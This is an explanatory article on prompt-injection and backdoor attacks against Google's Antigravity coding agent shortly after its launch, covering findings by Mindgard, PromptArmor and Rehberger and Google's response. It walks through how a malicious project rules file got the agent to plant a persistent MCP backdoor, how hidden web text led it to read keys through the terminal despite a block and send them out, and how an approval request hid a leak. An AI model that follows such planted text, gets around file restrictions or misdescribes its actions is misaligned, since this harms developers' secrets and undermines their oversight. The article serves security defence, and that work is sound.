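# Security flaws found in Google's Antigravity coding tool within days of its November 2025 launch

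## What Antigravity is and how its agent was restricted at launch

Google Antigravity is an agentic integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor in which an AI agent can edit files, run commands and browse the web by itself. Google released it on 18 November 2025, the same day as its Gemini 3 model. Within a week, two security firms had published demonstrations of attacks on it. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a malicious project that installs a persistent backdoor, a hidden way to run an attacker's code that remains after the program is closed or even reinstalled. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a web page that makes the agent leak a developer's credentials. In both, the agent carried out the attack using abilities that Google had deliberately given it.

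### An editor built around agents

On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Google Antigravity* (2025) that the product looked at first glance like another copy of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the Microsoft editor whose public source code underlies many AI editors. Antigravity is probably based on one of these, Windsurf. Google had paid about $2.4 billion earlier in 2025 for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's code, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, called Antigravity basically the outcome of that deal. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, and he found several of them again when he checked Antigravity.

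Antigravity adds tools for running agents to a code editor. In its launch post for developers, Google (2025) described two ways of working. The Editor View is a familiar code editor with AI assistance. The Manager Surface, or Agent Manager, lets a user start several agents at once in different workspaces (the project folders a user opens) and check on them later. In Google's example, an agent writes a new feature, starts the application from the terminal and then tests it in a browser, "all without synchronous human intervention". The main agent can start a browser subagent, a second agent that opens and uses web pages.

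Google did not expect users to follow every action an agent took. Agents produce what Google calls Artifacts, such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, and users check those because scrolling through a log of every tool the agent used is tedious. Artifacts work well for checking whether a new button works, but less well for noticing an attack, which would leave traces in the log and perhaps none in a screenshot. In its announcement, as carried by TechSpot, Google said that agents could not yet run unattended for days at a time but were getting closer. PromptArmor concluded from this that most agents would be running unwatched at any given moment.

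### Why outside text can steer the agent

A language model takes its input as one long run of text. In Antigravity, that text includes Google's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, standing rules, the user's message, and whatever the agent opens as it works, such as source files, web pages and error messages. The model's next action depends on all of this text, so it may follow instructions it finds on a web page. Developers can label the page as content rather than instructions, and training can teach the model to give more weight to the user's words, but these measures only make the problem less likely, because nothing in the model's design prevents it.

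Prompt injection is text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in material the model reads while working, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the victim's computer. TechTalks' *Prompt injection attack tricks Google's Antigravity into stealing your secrets* reports that in PromptArmor's demonstration, the model treated hidden text on a page like any other instruction in its prompt.

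It is debatable whether this weakness is permanent. In a Hacker News discussion of PromptArmor's attack, one commenter noted that older flaws also came from mixing code with data, and that programmers had found ways to contain them. One example was SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. That is true, but the usual fix for SQL injection depends on a formal language. The programmer writes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. English has no equivalent way to separate the two, and an assistant meant to read a guide and act on it has to take some direction from what it reads.

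Rehberger found that Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude often refused to download and run a script from the internet, but then found phrasings that got past both. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red that such refusals are "suggestions, and not a security boundary".

How much an injection can achieve depends on what the agent can reach. Meta had proposed a rule of thumb, the "Rule of Two", which participants in the Hacker News thread quoted at length. Under it, until injections can be reliably detected, an agent should combine at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, a stranger can use injected text to instruct it to fetch a secret and send it out, which is called data exfiltration. If a task needs all three, Meta advises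 against letting the agent run autonomously and recommends human approval or another reliable check.

An Antigravity agent with its browser tools switched on had all three: it read web pages and other people's code, it worked in folders where developers often keep passwords, and it could open web addresses. Opening an address can send data to whoever runs the site, because the browser transmits the full address, and arbitrary text can be added to the end of it.

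One commenter noted that the rule doesn't stop every attack, since an agent with no private data could still encounter a page telling it to run harmful code. A backdoor like the one Mindgard planted doesn't require access to secrets. Others objected that the value comes from combining all three. Willison wrote in the same thread that coding agents are far more useful when they can run their code to test it, but an agent that can run any code can also read any file that code can reach.

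### The launch settings

This section describes Antigravity as it was in November 2025. Google has since changed several names and defaults, and it added a restrictive Secure Mode in December.

Antigravity's first check, workspace trust, came from VS Code. When a user opens a folder for the first time, the editor asks whether they trust the project's authors. This is meant to stop a downloaded project from running code without the user's permission. Users who say no in VS Code can still do much of their work. Mindgard found that saying no in Antigravity left the agent's chat panel stuck on a loading message. Users had to say yes to use the agent, the product's main feature, so their answer was little indication of whether the project could be trusted.

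A setup screen at first launch offered four modes. An early guide, codemeetai's *AntiGravity*, lists them as agent-driven, agent-assisted and review-driven development, in decreasing order of autonomy, and a custom configuration that left the choice to the user. Google preselected agent-assisted development and marked it as recommended. The labels were easy to misread. codemeetai described review-driven development as a mode in which the agent reviews code written by a human, but Flutter's *Google Antigravity*, later documentation for Google's app-building toolkit, explains that the agent asks for approval of each command in this mode. The modes set two underlying policies, and under the recommended mode both left the decision to the model.

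One was the terminal execution policy, meant to keep the agent from running a harmful command unseen. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* gives three values:

- Off: the agent never runs a command without approval, except for commands on an allow list.
- Auto: the agent judges for each command whether to ask. This was the default.
- Turbo: the agent always runs commands without asking, except for commands on a deny list.

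Software enforces the Off setting and the two lists. Antigravity compares the command with the list and, under Off, waits for a click if it finds no match. The comparison is fairly crude. On Mac and Linux command lines, an entry matches any command that begins with the same words, so an entry consisting of a program's name covers everything that program can do. In Windows PowerShell, the words can appear anywhere in the command, as long as they are together. Auto relies instead on the model's own judgment of the command, and after a successful injection the model is already following someone else's instructions. Google seems to have recognized the difference. Its public known issues page, which listed weaknesses that Google already knew about and paid no bounty for, included command execution through injected text under Auto and Turbo, but asked researchers to file a report if the policy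 was Off.

The other setting was the review policy, which determined whether the agent stopped to show its plan before carrying it out. The options were Always Proceed, Agent Decides (the default) and Request Review. Request Review gave users the chance to catch a bad plan, but they approved only the plan, not each file that the agent then read or wrote. Users could also start a conversation in a Fast mode, in which the agent went straight to the task, so there were presumably fewer plans to review.

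Three further settings set limits on files and web addresses, and these did not depend, at least on paper, on the model's judgement.

Access to files outside the workspace was off by default, since an agent asked to fix a website does not need the rest of the user's home folder. The one exception was the application's own folder, where Antigravity keeps Artifacts and other data. Mindgard discovered that Google's documentation gave the wrong location for this folder. The actual folder also held configuration files.

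Access to files listed in .gitignore was off as well. Developers use this list to tell Git, the standard version-control program, which files to leave out of the shared history. It often includes a file named .env that holds passwords and access keys. According to PromptArmor, the default setting blocked the agent's built-in file-reading tool from opening anything on the list. The block did not cover the terminal, which was a separate tool with its own policy. On its known issues page, Google said the agent was cautious with sensitive files, but "there's no enforcement".

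Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes two lists that control which sites Antigravity's browser can open. Google keeps a denylist of dangerous sites on its servers, and the browser checks each site's name against it. If the server does not respond, the browser blocks the page. The allowlist is a text file on the user's computer. If a site is on neither list, the user gets a prompt and can add it to the allowlist. These lists should help keep the browser subagent away from pages with planted text and limit where it can send data. How much they help depends on their entries, which most users probably did not write themselves, since the setup screen offered to fill in a default list. The subagent worked only if the user had enabled the browser tools.

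### The warning to new users

PromptArmor reports that Antigravity showed a warning about data exfiltration when a user first opened it, and the workspace trust dialog warned that the agent might take "unsafe actions based on the files' content", which could lead to data exfiltration or data loss. Mindgard considered that wording too narrow because a malicious project could run arbitrary code on the machine, and data loss is only one possible result.

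PromptArmor objected to relying on a warning at all. A warning protects users who can act on it, in this case by keeping secrets away from the agent or watching what it does. But Google had promoted agents that work unwatched, and its recommended settings let the model determine when to involve a human. PromptArmor found it "extremely implausible" that users would check every action and also keep sensitive data out of reach. That seems right for most developers, who can hardly work on an application without the credentials it needs, although a careful one could have set the terminal policy to Off and trimmed the allowlist on the first day.

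### Rules files and the MCP configuration file

Two kinds of file matter for what Mindgard did. One is the rules file, a text file of standing instructions for the agent. Teams use rules to set house style, such as requiring one programming language, or to make the agent ask before it edits anything. A user can keep global rules, and a project can bring its own in a folder named .agent. A university course page, INFS4205/7205, lists four ways a rule can take effect: always, when the user mentions it, when the agent classes it as relevant, or when the agent is working on files of a certain type.

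Antigravity gave a project's rules, which come from whoever wrote the project and so possibly from a stranger, precedence over the messages that the user types. Mindgard read the application's code and reconstructed an order of precedence with Google's safety policies at the top, followed by the application's built-in instructions, the user's global rules, the project's rules, the descriptions of the tools and, last, the user's messages. This ranking is hard to call a malfunction, since project rules would be of little use if any request could override them, but it made a great deal depend on the trust question, which users could not sensibly refuse.

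The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Google's *MCP* gives examples of an agent looking up a live database's structure before writing a query, or filing a ticket in a project tracker. Each connection goes through a small program called an MCP server. Users can install common servers from a built-in store. For others, they edit the MCP configuration file, which tells Antigravity which outside tools to start and with which commands. Antigravity had no approval step for the agent's use of a connected server; Rehberger found that users could only disable individual tools.

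The terminal execution policy does not apply to commands in the MCP configuration file, because Antigravity itself, rather than the agent, runs them. It does so every time it starts, before the user has opened a project or answered any question about trust. The file is stored in the application's own folder, outside every workspace.

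## Mindgard's finding: a project that installs a lasting backdoor

Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's head researcher, and colleagues found the flaw on 19 November 2025, the day after Google released Antigravity. The firm reported it to Google the same day and went public on 25 November, according to the timeline in Mindgard's *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025). The attacker uses a rules file they control to change the MCP configuration file, which they cannot reach directly.

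### From a greeting to a backdoor

The attacker adds two files to the .agent folder of a project that could otherwise be ordinary working code. One is a rule in plain English, and the other is a replacement for the user's MCP configuration file. The victim opens the project in Antigravity and, when asked, agrees to trust it.

The attack begins when the user sends the agent any message, because Antigravity gives the model the project's rules along with each one. When Mindgard sent "hi", the agent copied the project's file over the one in the user's home folder.

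The agent had several ways to write that file, and Google had attached different checks to them. Copying the file through the terminal would have been subject to the terminal execution policy. A tool for writing whole files tended to ask the user for confirmation. A third tool, for replacing text inside an existing file, did not ask in Mindgard's test, so Mindgard wrote the rule to demand that tool and exclude the other two. All three could put the same content in the same place, so the protection depended on a choice of tool that the attacker could control.

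At every later launch, before the user opens a project, Antigravity runs the command in the replaced file, as it would for any MCP server. The command doesn't have to start a real server, because Antigravity can only find out whether the program works as one by running it.

In the demonstration, the command only wrote a success message to a text file in the computer's temporary folder and then waited 15 seconds. Mindgard pointed out that an attacker's command could instead download ransomware or send out data. The command ran with the same privileges as the person using Antigravity. On most computers, that is enough to read and change nearly everything in that person's home folder, including source code and saved keys, but not to alter the operating system. Mindgard also listed adding a user account as a possible use, though that normally requires administrator rights.

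The backdoor survived reinstallation because the configuration file is in the user's home folder, separate from the application. Uninstalling Antigravity left the file behind, and a new installation read it again at launch. Closing the malicious project did not help either. To remove the backdoor, the user had to know about the file and delete it by hand. Deleting it would not undo anything the command had already done, and writing to the agent in the malicious project again would presumably reinstall the backdoor.

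Mindgard ran its test a day after the release, when the user's configuration file was presumably still empty, and the rule had the agent assume it was empty. On a computer with several outside tools already connected, the edit might have failed or erased those connections, and an attentive user could notice the erasure. Mindgard did not describe a test of that case.

### Why the agent followed the rule

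The table sets out the order of precedence that Mindgard reconstructed, from highest to lowest, and who writes each kind of instruction.

| Source of instructions | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Safety policies | Google |
| The application's built-in instructions | Google |
| Global rules | The user |
| Project rules | The project's author |
| Descriptions of the tools | Google |
| Chat messages | The user |

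The project's rules take priority over the user's chat messages, but the user's global rules take priority over the project's rules. A user could therefore have written a global rule against changing the configuration file, but it would only have been an instruction to the model, with no software to enforce it. Mindgard did not report trying this.

The system prompt, the text that the application gives the model in every conversation, made project rules even stronger. It described them as "user-defined" and said the model "MUST ALWAYS FOLLOW" them "WITHOUT ANY EXCEPTION". Mindgard's malicious rule referred to this sentence. The "user-defined" label was wrong in this case, since the user had not written the rule and might never have seen it.

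Mindgard argued that companies should treat system prompts as sensitive because knowing the wording helps an attacker, as it clearly helped Mindgard. It disagreed with guidance from OWASP, an organisation that publishes advice on software security, that a disclosed system prompt is not a real risk in itself. Another researcher, Adam Swanda, extracted part of the same prompt within minutes on release day. In a post archived as the AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), Swanda concluded that developers should neither count on a system prompt staying secret nor use it as a security control. That seems the safer assumption, given how quickly Swanda extracted the text.

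Mindgard also published the agent's logged reasoning from the "hi" test, lightly redacted. Most of it is about a contradiction in the rule, which forbade the agent to read the old text even though the editing tool needed that text in order to replace it. The agent returns to this problem repeatedly, calling it a paradox and a catch-22. It considers other tools, including the terminal and a search function, but rules them out because they would break the attacker's instructions. In one entry, it suggests that the contradiction might be a deliberate test. In another, it reasons that it must follow the instructions without exception, even if they conflict, and should therefore try the edit.

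In the log, the agent never considers whether someone who has just typed a greeting would want a settings file replaced. It expresses worry in one entry about what will happen afterwards, but in the rest it takes the task as given and looks for a way to complete it. Logged reasoning is not a reliable account of what caused a model's behaviour, and the published entries stop before the edit, so they don't show how the agent got around the contradiction. Mindgard's evidence that the copy succeeded is a screenshot of the chat. Still, it is hard to argue from the log that a more careful reading of the rule would have protected the user, since the agent had examined the rule at length and found it contradictory, but never asked the user about it.

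### The settings that did not stop it

Mindgard reported that the attack also worked, without any request for confirmation, with these settings at their strictest:

- Review-driven development, the most restrictive of the preset modes.
- Terminal execution policy set to Off.
- Review policy set to Request Review.
- Access to files outside the workspace switched off.

The terminal policy made no difference because the agent changed the configuration file with an editing tool, and Antigravity itself ran the command. Mindgard contrasted this with Johann Rehberger's attacks on Antigravity, which it said required the policy to be on Auto. A user who switched the policy to Off after reading about Rehberger's findings would still have been exposed to the attack Mindgard found.

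Request Review applies to plans, and a single edit may not have produced one. Mindgard did not explain why the setting failed.

The file-access setting should have mattered most, since the configuration file lies outside every workspace. Mindgard concluded that Antigravity did not enforce the setting. Antigravity may instead have been applying Google's exception for the application's own folder, which contained the configuration file. In that case, the mistake was to keep the file, which can start programs, in a folder where the agent was allowed to write. The result for the user was the same, and Mindgard found no setting that prevented the attack.

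The user could have noticed the activity, because the agent described its actions in the chat window. Mindgard said an attacker could reword the rule to make the agent say less, and pointed to Swanda's finding as another way to hide the activity. Antigravity's system prompt instructed the model to follow messages marked with a special tag and not to acknowledge them to the user. The application did not remove these tags from web pages, so an attacker could put them there. Swanda's injected instructions worked every time with the tag and less often without it. But the user still had to accept the file change in that test, and neither Swanda nor Mindgard reported combining the two techniques.

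### Windows and macOS

Several news reports said the flaw affected both Windows and Mac computers. They include CybersecAsia's *Another wakeup call about the risks of AI-driven development tools* (2025), which credits its account of Portnoy's work to Forbes, and The Mainstream's *Google’s Antigravity AI coding platform faces security concerns after launch* (2025). Neither article describes a test on a Mac.

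Mindgard's report shows the attack only on Windows. The test command uses PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, the log shows Windows file locations, and the report never mentions macOS. The attack would probably work on macOS with a different command, because it relies on the agent and the configuration file rather than on anything specific to Windows, but the published evidence doesn't show this. The public vulnerability database entry, AVID (2026), credits Portnoy and Mindgard and repeats the firm's summary, so it does not add a second test.

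### Whether workspace trust was a real barrier

The attack worked only if the victim opened a malicious project and said that they trusted its authors. Someone who used Antigravity only for their own code was not exposed unless an attacker tampered with that code. One could also argue that the AI agent changed little. A trusted project in ordinary VS Code can also run code with the user's privileges, and that code can install a backdoor. On this view, trusting the project already gave the attacker all the access they needed.

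Mindgard replied that users had no real choice, because trust was "the entry point to the product". According to The Mainstream, Portnoy observed that most users end up granting trust to get the AI features. CybersecAsia noted that attackers could pose as helpful developers to get people to run their code.

VS Code's designers intended the trust question to be used differently. Microsoft explained in *Workspace Trust* (2021) that a user who answers no enters Restricted Mode, where they can look through the code more safely and "eventually make an informed decision". According to the editor's current documentation, also titled *Workspace Trust*, users can still browse and edit files in this mode. By late 2026, VS Code opened new folders in Restricted Mode by default and showed a banner instead of asking at once.

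The contrast is less sharp than Mindgard made it. Restricted Mode also disables AI agents and blocks the terminal and debugging by default, so VS Code users must also trust a project before an agent can work on it. The documentation for this mode describes the editor a year after Mindgard's test, when agents had become a larger part of it. Antigravity is built on VS Code, so its plain text editor probably still worked in an untrusted folder. Mindgard showed only that the agent's chat panel was stuck. "Unusable without trust" is therefore fair for a product that people install for its agent, but probably not literally true of the whole program.

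Users could have looked through a project before trusting it. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends this, including checking files that can start programs, such as MCP server settings. Someone who followed that advice might have found Mindgard's two files, which were not disguised. But developers are used to looking for dangerous code, and the file that set off the attack was a page of English instructions. A malicious rule could also arrive later, in an update to a project the user already trusted, and Antigravity would presumably not show the trust prompt again.

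The attack therefore required the user to trust the project, but that requirement was a weak defence. Mindgard's stronger point is that agreeing to trust one project led to a command that ran every time Antigravity launched, before any later trust prompt. Malicious code in a trusted VS Code project could do similar damage, but Antigravity also offered settings meant to limit its agent after the user granted trust, and none of them stopped this attack.

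Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes similar attacks through project files on other AI coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex, Amazon's Kiro and Cursor. It sorts the attacks by how much the victim has to do and whether the code runs at once or after a delay. Vendors had fixed some of the flaws by April 2026 and were still working on others.

An editor can also let its agent work in a project the user does not trust, as IBM's coding tool Bob does. According to IBM's *Workspace trust*, Bob requires the user's approval before the agent uses any tool in an untrusted folder, even if the user has turned on automatic approval elsewhere, and it ignores MCP servers configured in the project. Ignoring those servers would not have been enough against Mindgard's attack, which copied the configuration from the project into the user's home folder. But the approval request would have come before the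 copy, and a user who had only typed "hi" would have had good reason to refuse.

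## PromptArmor's finding and related ways of stealing data

Unlike Mindgard's attack, which required a malicious project, PromptArmor's worked on a developer's own, trustworthy code, because the attacker's text was on a web page that the developer asked the agent to read. Willison linked to the demonstration on 25 November 2025, the same day that Mindgard disclosed its attack and Johann Rehberger published five more findings about Antigravity.

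### From an online guide to the attacker's log

The developer in PromptArmor's scenario wants to connect an application to a new AI payments feature in Oracle's business software. They find an implementation guide on a blog, give Antigravity the address and ask for help. Halfway down the guide, the attacker has hidden a passage in one-point type, too small for a person to read. The agent receives it along with the rest of the page.

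The passage contained instructions for the agent to collect code and credentials, add them to a web address and send the browser subagent there. The instructions described this as part of the job, with the data going to a tool that would help the developer understand the integration, but no such tool existed. The only safeguard at this point was the model's own judgement, and Gemini's logged reasoning included a plan for using the invented tool.

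Gemini looked through the code and tried to open the .env file, which held kels for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The developer had listed this file in .gitignore, so Antigravity's default setting stopped Gemini's file-reading tools from opening it. The reasoning log that PromptArmor captured recorded that two of these tools had failed but that a terminal command might work, since it operates "at the shell level". Gemini then printed the file in the terminal.

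The restriction did not cover terminal commands, which can read anything the user's account can read unless the operating system or a sandbox prevents it. According to PromptArmor, Gemini used the terminal to get around the restriction without being told to by the attacker's instructions. If so, an attacker could get past the restriction without knowing about it.

According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor reads .env even though it is on .cursorignore*, Cursor's ignore file cannot block terminal commands either, which is a known limitation. Antigravity later gained a terminal sandbox that also blocks files listed in .gitignore. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, the user UglyBagOfMostlyWater complained that the sandbox cut the agent off from installed packages, which developers routinely list in .gitignore.

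The terminal execution and review policies could also have stopped the agent here, but by default they let the model decide whether to ask the developer for approval, and PromptArmor describes no such request. Printing a file looks harmless on its own, but it was harmful here because of what the agent was about to do with the output.

Next, the agent ran a short Python script to put the code and keys into a form that a web address can hold. It added the result to a webhook.site address and told the browser subagent to open it. The browser's allowlist should have led to a prompt, but Antigravity's default list included webhook.site, so the subagent opened the page without one. According to Google, its denylist always overrides the allowlist, so webhook.site cannot have been on the denylist.

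Webhook.site lets anyone create an address and see every request that arrives there. Developers use such services to check what their own applications send, which is presumably why the site was on the list. But an entry for the whole site covers an attacker's address as well as the developer's.

Rehberger had already found a similar flaw in ChatGPT in August 2025, as Willison (2025) described in *The Summer of Johann*. ChatGPT accepted images from a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone could set up storage and log the requests.

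### Why opening an address leaks data

An invented secret shows the route. Suppose the .env file contains the password "maple street 4417".

1. The terminal command prints the password, and Antigravity adds the output to the text the model is working from.
2. The Python script replaces the spaces, which web addresses cannot contain, and produces "maple%20street%204417".
3. The agent puts this at the end of the attacker's webhook.site address, after a question mark. Websites normally use that part of an address for things like search terms.
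4. The browser subagent opens the address. To request the page, the browser sends the site's server everything after the site's name, including the password.
5. The server records the request, and the attacker reads the password in the log.

The theft is complete once the request arrives. The page can be blank or show an error, and the subagent doesn't have to type, click or download anything. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent the theft, because encryption hides the request only from outsiders, and the attacker reads it at the receiving end. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the log contained AWS credentials and pieces of private code.

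### What the attack depended on

PromptArmor accepted the recommended settings by clicking "next" during setup. The attack also required the browser tools to be enabled. Google's tutorial for the later Antigravity 2.0 shows a permission prompt before the browser subagent starts.

TechTalks advised users to remove webhook.site from the allowlist and to require manual approval for every terminal command and browser action. Either change would probably have interrupted this attack. The user would have seen a request to print the password file if the terminal policy had been set to Off, or a browser prompt about an unfamiliar site if webhook.site had not been on the allowlist.

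Removing one site is the weaker measure, though, because an attacker might find another site on the list that logs requests. Willison also asked whether the agent could have sent the data with curl, a terminal program that makes web requests and would not have been subject to the browser's lists. PromptArmor did not report trying this, but the agent was already using the terminal to read the file and encode its contents, so it could probably have sent the keys without the browser.

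Willison advised developers to give coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key would do little damage.

PromptArmor showed one successful attack and gave no success rate. A language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. Even a low success rate might be enough for an attacker, since a planted page can stay online and reach many visitors. A second team, CovertSwarm, lends some support to the finding by reporting that it stole data through Antigravity after pointing the agent at a code library's documentation.

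PromptArmor mentioned three other exfiltration flaws that did not need the browser tools, but gave no details. Some may be the ones Rehberger described.

Although the developer told the agent to follow the guide, asking for help with an integration doesn't imply permission to send anyone their keys. They also had little chance of spotting the problem by reading the guide first, because the page they saw differed from the text the agent received. The attack is still somewhat like getting a developer to install a malicious package, since the attacker has to get them to choose the page.

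Another objection is that the user could have watched the chat and stopped the agent. PromptArmor replies that people running several agents won't watch each one. This seems plausible, although the firm did not measure how closely people watch.

Having a user present may not help much if the agent describes its actions misleadingly. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) got Antigravity to leak a key after it asked the user for approval. The request mentioned only a "visual debug token", not the command or destination, and the user approved it.

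Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. PromptArmor did not, because Google had indicated that it already knew about the risk of data exfiltration. A private report may achieve little in that case, and publication at least warns users. But knowing that an agent can leak data is different from knowing that the default allowlist contains a site that logs requests. Google could have removed that entry quickly, so a few days' notice might have been enough.

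### Rehberger's five findings

In the post for Embrace The Red, Rehberger demonstrated five weaknesses but withheld the injected text.

Rehberger showed that an attacker's instructions in a source file could make the agent download and run a script under the default Auto policy. He had the agent fetch the script from a remote server because one could argue that Auto was right to allow an injection that only opens the calculator, a common harmless test. The script did open the calculator, but it could have contained anything.

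**Invisible text.** Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters but that most programs do not display. Gemini reads them as text and follows instructions written in them. A developer could find PromptArmor's tiny type in the page's source, but could read a file containing tag characters line by line without seeing them. Rehberger recommended automated checks for them. Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that Google had known about this weakness for over a year and had not fixed it in the model or in the interface applications use to access the model, so every product built on Gemini inherited it.

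**Outside tools without approval.** Rehberger showed how an attacker could exploit the missing approval step for MCP tools. The developer had the agent fetch a ticket from Linear, a project tracker, and invisible instructions in the ticket led the agent to run the attacker's code. Rehberger suggested letting read-only tools run automatically and requiring approval for tools that change things or reach outside systems, but noted that even a read-only tool can leak data.

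Antigravity could leak data through read_url_content, a tool that fetched the text of web pages for the agent without asking for approval. A prompt injection made the agent read the .env file and request a web address containing the file's contents. PromptArmor's attack worked in much the same way but used the browser.

Antigravity could leak secrets through its chat panel, which loaded images from other servers. Rehberger planted instructions in a source file and asked the agent to explain the file. The agent read the developer's secrets and wrote an image link that contained them. When Antigravity tried to load the image, it sent the secrets to the server in the link. Willison says another researcher, P1njc70r, had reported this leak the week before.

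Rehberger found Antigravity harder to attack when the model planned first or spent longer reasoning, but gave no figures and did not consider this a complete defence.

### The earlier reports to Windsurf

Rehberger had reported both data leaks to Windsurf in May 2025. According to Embrace the Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration*, he also reported on 30 May that Windsurf did not require approval for outside tools. In his demonstration of this flaw, a comment in a source file made Windsurf's agent copy a message from a private Slack channel to a public one. Windsurf confirmed receipt within days, but Rehberger heard nothing more about the report until he began publishing his Windsurf research in August. The company's chief executive then told him that it was working on fixes.

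The posts were part of the Month of AI Bugs, Rehberger's August series on flaws in AI tools. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists four posts about Windsurf, including one on invisible instructions. These weaknesses were therefore public almost three months before Antigravity's release.

Two security firms independently found similar leaks in Windsurf. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes an attack in which instructions in a file's name make the agent send information about the user and the project to an outside site. Tenable reported it in July and suggested in September that Windsurf require approval for the page-reading tool, but Windsurf had released no fix when Tenable published in October. Windsurf considered workspace trust a partial protection. Tenable objected that users who declined to trust a folder lost the AI features, the same problem Mindgard later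 found in Antigravity.

HiddenLayer (2025) used instructions in a project's introductory file to make Windsurf send out a secret from .env, even with automatic execution turned off. The firm wrote to Windsurf in August and followed up, but received no response. It published its findings in October.

According to Tenable's advisory, Windsurf's page-reading tool is named read_url_content, the same name Rehberger found in Antigravity. This is good evidence for his view that Antigravity inherited the flaw with the licensed code, but it doesn't show that the people who prepared Antigravity's release knew about the reports. Rehberger said it was unclear from outside why the product had known vulnerabilities, and guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team "a bit off guard".

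### What the two sets of findings have in common

PromptArmor and Rehberger got data out through different features that Antigravity used for ordinary work. Opening a page, fetching its text and displaying a picture all send a request to a server, so blocking one leaves the others open.

Both also found that Antigravity relied on the model's judgement as a safeguard. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper on the Month of AI Bugs, identifies this reliance, weak isolation and missing human approval as recurring design failures in coding agents from several companies.

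Rehberger thought that Google could make the default settings secure with "relatively simple bug fixes". In August, Willison had been less optimistic about such tools, observing that companies mostly left flaws open when fixing them would make the product much less useful. Each view fits some of Antigravity's flaws. Google could remove webhook.site from its list of allowed sites, or stop loading images from unknown servers, with little effect on most users. Requiring approval before every web request would be harder to accept in a product that Google had promoted for working without constant supervision.

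## Google's response, the later fixes and the reception

### Mindgard's report, 19 to 25 November 2025

Mindgard sent its finding to Google's Vulnerability Rewards Program, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Google confirmed on 20 November that it was investigating, then closed the report the next day as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". It said it would not track the flaw as a security bug "as we already know about this issue", and linked to its known issues page. Mindgard replied the same day that the page did not describe the flaw it had found, and Google reopened the report.

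Mindgard was still waiting for an answer when it published on 25 November. Late that day, Google asked which review policy Mindgard had used. Mindgard replied that the attack worked even under Request Review. Google then said it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether to fix the flaw. It initially judged the flaw "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", though a panel would look at it again. Mindgard had no decision to report when it last updated its post on 8 December 2025.

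Mindgard's timing is open to criticism. It published six days after reporting the flaw to Google, while Google had the case open again, and it printed the malicious rule and the configuration file in full. Rehberger, who published the same day, withheld the injected text. But Google had already rejected Mindgard's report once, and it mentioned the product team only after the flaw was public.

### Whether the flaw was already on Google's list

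According to Rehberger in Embrace The Red, Google started documenting known issues after researchers began sending in reports on launch day. The known-issues page had two entries, both about untrusted content influencing the agent. One covered data exfiltration and the other covered command execution.

On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the data exfiltration entry. The earlier text mentioned leaks only through Markdown, the formatting language in which the agent writes links and images. Google had added "tool invocation" and leaks "by other means". Mindgard complained that Google had made the change "in stealth" and asked it to be open about such edits. That request seems fair, since Google was citing this page to reject reports. But the edit did not affect Mindgard's case, because the new wording concerned leaks and Mindgard had demonstrated a backdoor. The wording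 fit the findings of Rehberger and PromptArmor much better.

Mindgard argued that its attack was not prompt injection. Antigravity loads a project's rules by design, so in Mindgard's view the agent was obeying trusted instructions rather than being misled by untrusted data. This is hard to accept, because Google's description covered untrusted input in "source code, or any other processed content". A rules file written by an attacker in a stranger's project fits that description, even though Antigravity treated the file as trusted.

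Mindgard had a better argument based on the terminal policy. Google knew about the general weakness, but it had asked on its page for reports of flaws found with the policy set to Off, as it was when Mindgard found this one. The attack did not use the agent's terminal tool in any case. The data exfiltration entry also did not mention programs that start at every launch or changes to configuration files.

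Google kept that wording for at least several months. In March 2026, *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quoted the same request for reports while discussing how an agent could cause code to run by editing a project's settings. ndevtk pointed out that Microsoft's agent in VS Code asks the user before editing sensitive files of this kind. A similar prompt before any change to the MCP configuration file would have interrupted Mindgard's attack.

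### Whether the list covered PromptArmor's attack

Google excluded the browser agent from both entries on its known issues page. In the scope line that Mindgard copied from the page, the agent is "out of scope for this known issues article". This contradicts Willison's description, given when linking to PromptArmor's demonstration, of injections through the browser agent as known issues that Google would not pay for.

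In PromptArmor's attack, the main agent read the guide, printed the keys and built the web address, which resembles the data exfiltration entry. The browser subagent, which Google had excluded from its known issues, then opened the address. Starting the subagent was arguably a "tool invocation" and therefore covered, but Google had only just added those words when PromptArmor's post was circulating, and the exclusion would mean little if every use of the browser by the main agent counted as a known issue.

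On the plainest reading, the list did not cover PromptArmor's route, so a private report from PromptArmor might have been eligible after all. The entries also did not mention that webhook.site was on the default allowlist.

### Google's case

Google said little in public. Briefly's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity*, a digest of an InfoWorld article, reports that Google was working on the issue and would post known problems publicly. CSO Online (2025) published the article on 27 November under almost the same title.

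Google's best defense is that it was open about the risk. It warned users about data exfiltration when they first started Antigravity, and it called the product a public preview, so nobody had reason to expect a finished tool. Publishing a list of unfixed weaknesses also informs users and saves researchers from reporting the same problem twice.

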